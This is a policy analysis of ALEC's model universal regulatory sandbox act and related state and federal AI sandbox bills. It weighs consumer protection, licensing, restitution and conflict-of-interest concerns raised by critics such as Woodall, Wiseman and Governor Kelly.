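Professional licensing is the main obstacle. In an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, pointed to scope-of-practice laws, which determine what each health profession may do. An AI system that renews prescriptions or recommends insurance policies is doing work the law reserves for licensed people. Kansas's universal sandbox would be of little use to a company offering such a system, because it doesn't waive licensing requirements or statutes.

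Relief is even harder to get for legal services, because in many states the courts regulate legal practice. ALEC's AI act excludes the judicial branch from the agencies that can sign a mitigation agreement, so there might be nobody who can grant the relief an AI legal adviser needs. Utah's law had the same gap until its 2026 amendments, which allow the AI office to make agreements with the judiciary.

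Newer AI laws are another target. In the toolkit, Morabito attacks Colorado's 2024 act, which imposed duties on companies that build or use AI for important decisions about people. A universal sandbox could in principle suspend such a law for one company. The federal government may block these laws first, since a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Even if those challenges succeed, they are unlikely to remove ordinary licensing laws, so health and insurance companies would still have a reason to apply to a sandbox.

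States cannot waive federal law, because the Constitution makes it supreme. Under Utah's agreements, the Food and Drug Administration therefore keeps its authority over medical software, and federal health privacy rules still apply. A prescription drug also still requires an order from a practitioner licensed to prescribe it. The universal act has a clause that treats participants as licensed for federal purposes, but ALEC's AI act does not. Utah's pilots avoid the problem by putting a licensed physician's name on every prescription, including those that no physician has individually reviewed. A company that wants relief from federal rules must get it from the federal government, and Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would create such waivers for AI developers.

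## The dispute over consumer protection

Most critics of sandboxes have focused on financial programmes or, since 2025, federal AI bills. The two local officials cited here, from Maryland and the District of Columbia, opposed sandboxes for lending and financial services, not universal ones. Their objections therefore apply to ALEC's model act only where its clauses resemble the bills they opposed. ALEC's text is better than those bills on several points and worse on a few.

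### Testing on paying customers

Wiseman (2022), who directed consumer protection for the District of Columbia's attorney general, called sandboxes "inherently dangerous" because companies use them to test products on people who lack the normal legal protections. His office had sued two online lenders, Opportunity Financial and Elevate Credit, over thousands of loans with interest rates of up to 250%, when the District capped rates at 24%. The lenders had presented themselves as suppliers of innovative algorithms to banks. Wiseman feared that the next company like them would use a sandbox waiver to protect itself.

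Supporters say the sandbox has built-in safeguards. Empey told Kansas senators that an obviously harmful idea would never be admitted, that a company acting in bad faith can be expelled, and that companies remain liable in civil court. ALEC's text does give the relief office the power to end a trial at any time by written notice, without going to court.

The screening is less reassuring because, although obviously harmful products are easy to refuse, a sandbox is for products whose effects nobody knows yet. The advisory committee has to judge these from the applicant's own account of the risks and the agency's report, if there is one. Expulsion comes after the harm, and the relief office depends largely on the participant to report that harm. Empey also mentioned environmental harm as a ground for refusal, but ALEC's criteria don't include it.

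Disclosure does little for people who click through a notice, and some of the people at risk never receive one. ALEC defines a consumer as someone who buys the product or enters into an agreement to get it, so a pedestrian hit by a test vehicle doesn't qualify. She gets no warning, and the participant's duty to report incidents doesn't cover her injury. This gap would hardly matter in a financial sandbox, where customers bear most of the losses, but a universal sandbox is also open to drones, food and machinery.

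Admission to a sandbox can mislead customers. Meeks (2025), an assistant attorney general in Maryland, gave legislators the example of Payactiv, which advances workers part of their wages before payday. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, admitted Payactiv to a sandbox it had set up in 2019. The bureau later learned that the company was using the sandbox order in its marketing to suggest that the bureau had approved its products. In 2022 the bureau concluded that the sandbox had failed to produce innovation that helped consumers, although it has since restarted the programme under revised policies.

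ALEC's required notice could add to this kind of confusion. Companies must tell customers that the state has authorised the offering under the sandbox, but they don't have to say that the state doesn't endorse it. Requiring one more sentence in the notice would fix this omission.

### When an agency doesn't answer

The act treats an agency that misses its deadline as having no objection, although the agency may just be short of staff. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a review of ten years of such programmes, cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for that report had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. Those regulators were running their own sandboxes, whereas a universal sandbox can send applications to any agency in the state, and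 the model act provides no extra staff to review them.

The case for a deadline is still strong, because without one an agency could block an application by ignoring it. If an agency doesn't respond in time, the committee and the director must still agree before the application is approved. The revised text also directs the committee to consult each agency before admitting an applicant, apparently even an agency that never sent a report.

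The act's main weakness is that when an agency doesn't submit a report, no one independent has to describe the harm that each law prevents. The applicant must describe it but also wants the law waived, and the committee may have only the applicant's account. The notice to customers needn't list specific risks unless the relief office asks for them. The act could keep its deadline and require the relief office to write its own description of the harm when the agency doesn't.

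### Claims that depend on the waived law

The District's attorney general sued the two lenders under the District's consumer-protection and usury laws, and the settlements were to return at least $4.8 million to borrowers and cancel more than $1 million of debt. If a sandbox had waived the interest cap, a loan at 250% would have been legal, and borrowers would have had no claim for the excess interest.

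ALEC's text forbids waiving a law if that "would prevent a consumer from seeking restitution", which a court could read broadly or narrowly. If the court reads it broadly, the office can't waive any law that a customer could use to get money back. That would protect the interest cap. It might also protect some licensing laws, since some states let customers reclaim what they paid an unlicensed business. Companies would then have much less to gain from the sandbox. If the court reads it narrowly, the clause only preserves the right to sue. A customer of the AI insurance adviser could still go to court, but she would have to prove that the advice was careless or fraudulent, which is much harder than proving that the company had no licence.

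The act is also unclear about who may sue. It protects participants from "enforcement" of the waived laws and specifically bars prosecutors' charges and agencies' punitive actions. A court might or might not count a customer's lawsuit as enforcement. An order to repay customers is arguably not punitive, but a company would certainly contest that. Whether public officials can sue matters because few people who lose $200 will hire a lawyer, and the District's borrowers got their money because a public official sued for them.

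Empey is therefore right that participants remain liable, but that liability does little to help customers if the company has broken no rule. Legislators could let customers and the attorney general rely on waived laws when seeking compensation, while still barring fines and prosecutions. Some companies would then stay out of the sandbox, because the waiver would no longer protect them from the largest payouts. Legislatures have to choose between making compensation easier to win and attracting more companies, but ALEC's wording leaves that choice to the courts.

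### Governor Kelly's veto

Kelly (2025) supported the aim of the Kansas bill but vetoed it. In *Messages from the Governor*, she objected that an advisory committee could overrule existing law without proper oversight, which might let special interests do "an end-run around the legislative process". She also objected that the bill kept applications secret, which made it harder to see what those interests were doing.

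Her first reason was somewhat overstated for Kansas. The state's sandbox can waive regulations but not statutes, and the Kansas Attorney General's *General Regulatory Sandbox Program Advisory Committee* describes the committee as advisory. But regulations have the force of law, so her concern about oversight was reasonable.

It applies much better to ALEC's revised text, which lets the committee vote on waivers of statutes and removes the agencies' veto. The main check on the committee is the director, who also appoints most of its members. Supporters can correctly answer that a legislature chooses to delegate this power when it passes the act and can take it back. But that doesn't help much with a particular bad waiver, because nothing in the act lets the legislature cancel one.

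The revision also increases the risk from special interests in a way that Kelly didn't mention. The temporary members can come from the industry that an application concerns, and they may vote on that application. Their knowledge of the industry is useful, but they may be the applicant's suppliers, investors or rivals. Apart from its ban on government contractors, the act has no rule on conflicts of interest, so a state would have to rely on its general ethics laws.

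ALEC's revision largely meets the objection about secrecy by opening most applications and meetings to the public. The objection would have been fully justified against the first text. The relief office will still have to decide how much of a business plan counts as confidential. The public can find out about an application but has no formal right to comment on it. ALEC probably wasn't responding to Kelly, since Utah had opened its committee's meetings three years before her veto.

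### The sandbox paradox

Some of the best criticism comes from supporters of sandboxes. Knight and Mitchell's 2021 law review article, *The Sandbox Paradox*, warns that sandboxes may be unfair to competitors of the firms they admit. American Banker's *Done right, regulatory sandboxes can promote competition* explains that no firm will enter a sandbox unless it gains something, but whatever it gains may give it an edge over firms outside. A company that skips the normal licensing process can spend the money it saves on research or marketing while its rivals are still applying for licenses.

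The best evidence that sandboxes help their participants is also evidence for this paradox. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, measured access to capital, survival and patents among firms in Britain's financial sandbox. According to Allen, they concluded that the sandbox helped young firms raise money and innovate. One explanation is that regulators' involvement reduced investors' uncertainty about the rules, but the economists couldn't rule out that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. In that case, some of the money may have come at the expense of equally good firms outside the sandbox. The study doesn't measure whether customers were better off, and the economists cautioned that their results don't show that sandboxes improve welfare overall.

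ALEC's remedy is to count a competitor's place in the sandbox in an applicant's favour. This reduces the advantage of being first. Even an established firm might qualify, because the revised text allows existing ideas. The remedy doesn't repay a firm that has already spent money on a licence.

The remedy also weakens consumer protection, because each admission counts in favour of the next applicant, whatever the risk. If enough competitors follow, a state could suspend a law for most of an industry without a vote in the legislature. The clause is also badly drafted. It applies when a competitor "is or has been" a participant, so the committee would have to count a competitor in the applicant's favour even if the relief office had expelled it for harming customers. It would make more sense to count only competitors whose trials are going well.

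### The federal AI bills and their critics

Congress has considered several sandboxes of its own. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would have the White House science office run a sandbox for AI developers (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*). Companies could renew the two-year waivers for up to ten years in total, according to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*, which quotes Cruz's description of the sandbox as "a defined space bounded by guardrails for safety and accountability". H.R. 4801, a narrower bill covering AI in financial services, passed a House committee in June 2026. The CLARITY Act, a Senate cryptocurrency bill, contains a similar section. Senator Mike Lee's PIONEER Act of March 2026 is the closest to ALEC's model because it would create a general sandbox for products and services,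 according to Congress.wiki's *PIONEER Act*.

The most detailed attack, *Sandbox or Quicksand* (Woodall, 2026), goes through the financial bills clause by clause. It was written for the advocacy coalition Americans for Financial Reform. Many of its objections don't apply to ALEC's act.

| Woodall's objection to the federal financial bills | ALEC's revised text |
|---|---|
| Regulators must approve a project that "more likely than not" meets loose criteria | Director may refuse for any reason |
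| Regulators need a court order to rescind a waiver, even in an emergency | Relief office can end a trial by written notice |
| Customers need not learn that AI is in use or what data the company collects | Customers get a notice about the trial, but it need not mention AI or data |
| The company proposes its own substitute for the waived rule | No substitute rule is necessary |
| Companies set the size and length of the project | No cap on size; seven years at most |
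| Applicants need not explain the AI model or its data | Same gap, though the office can ask for more information |
| No public comment | No comment period, but public notice and mostly open meetings |

ALEC's act doesn't require a company to propose any alternative to the rule it wants waived, though Woodall complains that a company could propose a very weak one. The committee has to judge the company's plan for protecting customers, but the agreement only has to list the waived laws, so a careless office could leave the company's promises out.

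Only some of the other criticisms of the CLARITY Act's sandbox apply to ALEC's act. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) warned that firms would keep their profits and staff numbers low to remain eligible for the federal sandbox. ALEC's act has no size test, so it creates no such incentive. The federation also objected that the federal section is another attempt to override state AI laws, which can't apply to a state act. Its remark that every technology was once innovative does apply, because ALEC's definition of innovation excludes very little.

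The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (September 2026) argues that Cruz's bill would enable broad federal deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation. That charge hardly fits ALEC's act, which is openly meant for every industry. It is fairer when supporters recommend the act as AI policy, because a legislature that passed it for AI would also let companies seek waivers in mining, farming and lending.

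### Discrimination, privacy and repeated errors

Woodall cites studies in which automated lending systems widened racial gaps in approvals and prices, and he objects that the federal bills don't require AI projects to obey civil rights or fair lending law. A state waiver is less dangerous in lending because federal discrimination law still applies. The risk is greater in insurance because states do most of the regulating. Nothing in ALEC's act prevents a state from waiving its discrimination laws, unless the clause on restitution does.

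A company probably wouldn't ask to waive a civil rights law, because the relief office would have to publish the request. The more likely danger is that a waiver of its licensing law would let the company avoid inspections in which the insurance department might have found bias in its AI. The company may not know about the bias. Woodall points out that firms using off-the-shelf AI may not understand which data it relies on or how it weighs them.

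Privacy has even less protection. The House bill lets regulators write privacy rules for AI projects if they think it appropriate, which Woodall considers far too weak. ALEC's act doesn't mention customers' privacy, so a relief office would have to add its own conditions on personal data.

A mistake by an AI adviser can also mislead more people than one by a human adviser, because a flaw in the software can affect every customer in the same circumstances. Suppose the AI insurance adviser signs up 500 people a week and misreads a common type of policy from the first day. The relief office doesn't have to send any quarterly reports to the insurance department until two weeks after the second report. By then, about 14,000 people could have used the service. The department would learn of the problem sooner only if the company noticed and reported it, or if customers complained.

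One advantage of software is that it can keep a record of every recommendation, so the company can trace the customers affected by an error and correct it for all of them at once. The relief office can ask for those records. The office could also loosen supervision in stages, as Utah's AI office does, although ALEC's act doesn't require this.

Allen doubts that generative AI is useful enough to justify relaxing any rules. That part of her article is out of date, since its examples come from 2024 and early 2025, including a model that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". She has a stronger argument, taken from the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who think sandboxes make most sense in fields with little innovation. AI companies already attract enormous investment without any waivers. The best reply is that the sandbox is meant to let AI into licensed professions such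 as medicine and insurance advice, not to help AI in general. Those professions can be as closed as the fields Ford and Ashkenazy had in mind.

### Trials that never quite end

In *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services, Fintech, and AI*, a June 2026 fact sheet for the consumer group Public Citizen, Skerry warns that some firms never really leave a sandbox. The evidence comes from Canada, where the law professor Douglas Sarro studied how provincial securities regulators handled cryptocurrency trading platforms. Allen reports that Sarro found regulators kept using their sandbox tools to oversee platforms long after those firms had nominally left. The regulators also tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one from traditional securities, or after it had harmed enough people to attract public attention.

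ALEC's act avoids this on paper, because the waived laws apply again when the demonstration period ends. In practice, an office may find it hard to shut down a service with thousands of satisfied customers, and it will be harder after seven years than after two. West (2023), however, told Missouri legislators in *A Universal Sandbox in Missouri Can Promote Innovation and Regulatory Reform* that a seven-year limit in their bill might give participants a greater chance of success. That may be right for the companies, but if two years of sales haven't shown whether a rule is necessary, the trial was probably badly designed. If they have, the legislature should change the rule for everyone or let it apply again. The Missouri bill is older than ALEC's revision and had the same 24-month first period, so ALEC may have taken its timetable from there.

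### What thirty or forty trials can show

All state sandboxes together had only thirty or forty participants by early 2025, so even a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. If none of forty trials had seriously harmed anyone, the true share of harmful trials could still be as high as about 1 in 14, at the 95% confidence level. If one had, the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 13%. These figures treat the trials as a random sample of similar products, which is optimistic because the products can be as different as insurance and loans. A trial with thousands of customers can measure the safety of its own product quite precisely, but that result can't be assumed to hold for other products.

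Sandbox participants are also not typical firms. Allen points out that regulators learn nothing from a sandbox about firms that designed their products to comply with the law, or about firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them. This matters less when a legislature is deciding whether to exempt one product from a rule than when supporters cite a few successful trials to argue for repealing it, because repeal will also benefit firms that no relief office would have admitted.

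Some of the learning may be possible without waivers. The 2019 report from the United Nations adviser's office and Cambridge found that regulators could effectively resolve most questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial, and that offices which simply advise companies might get similar results for less money. Empey's companies that found they could already operate legally are an example. But if the law does forbid a company to sell its product, an advisory office can't help, and the company needs either a waiver or a new law.

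States could get more evidence by pooling their trials, and Empey and West recommend agreements that would let a participant in one state's sandbox sell in another's. A similar international effort had little success. A network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once, but only nine of the 38 applications passed the assessment. Allen notes that only two of those firms reached live testing and that the network hasn't run a second round.
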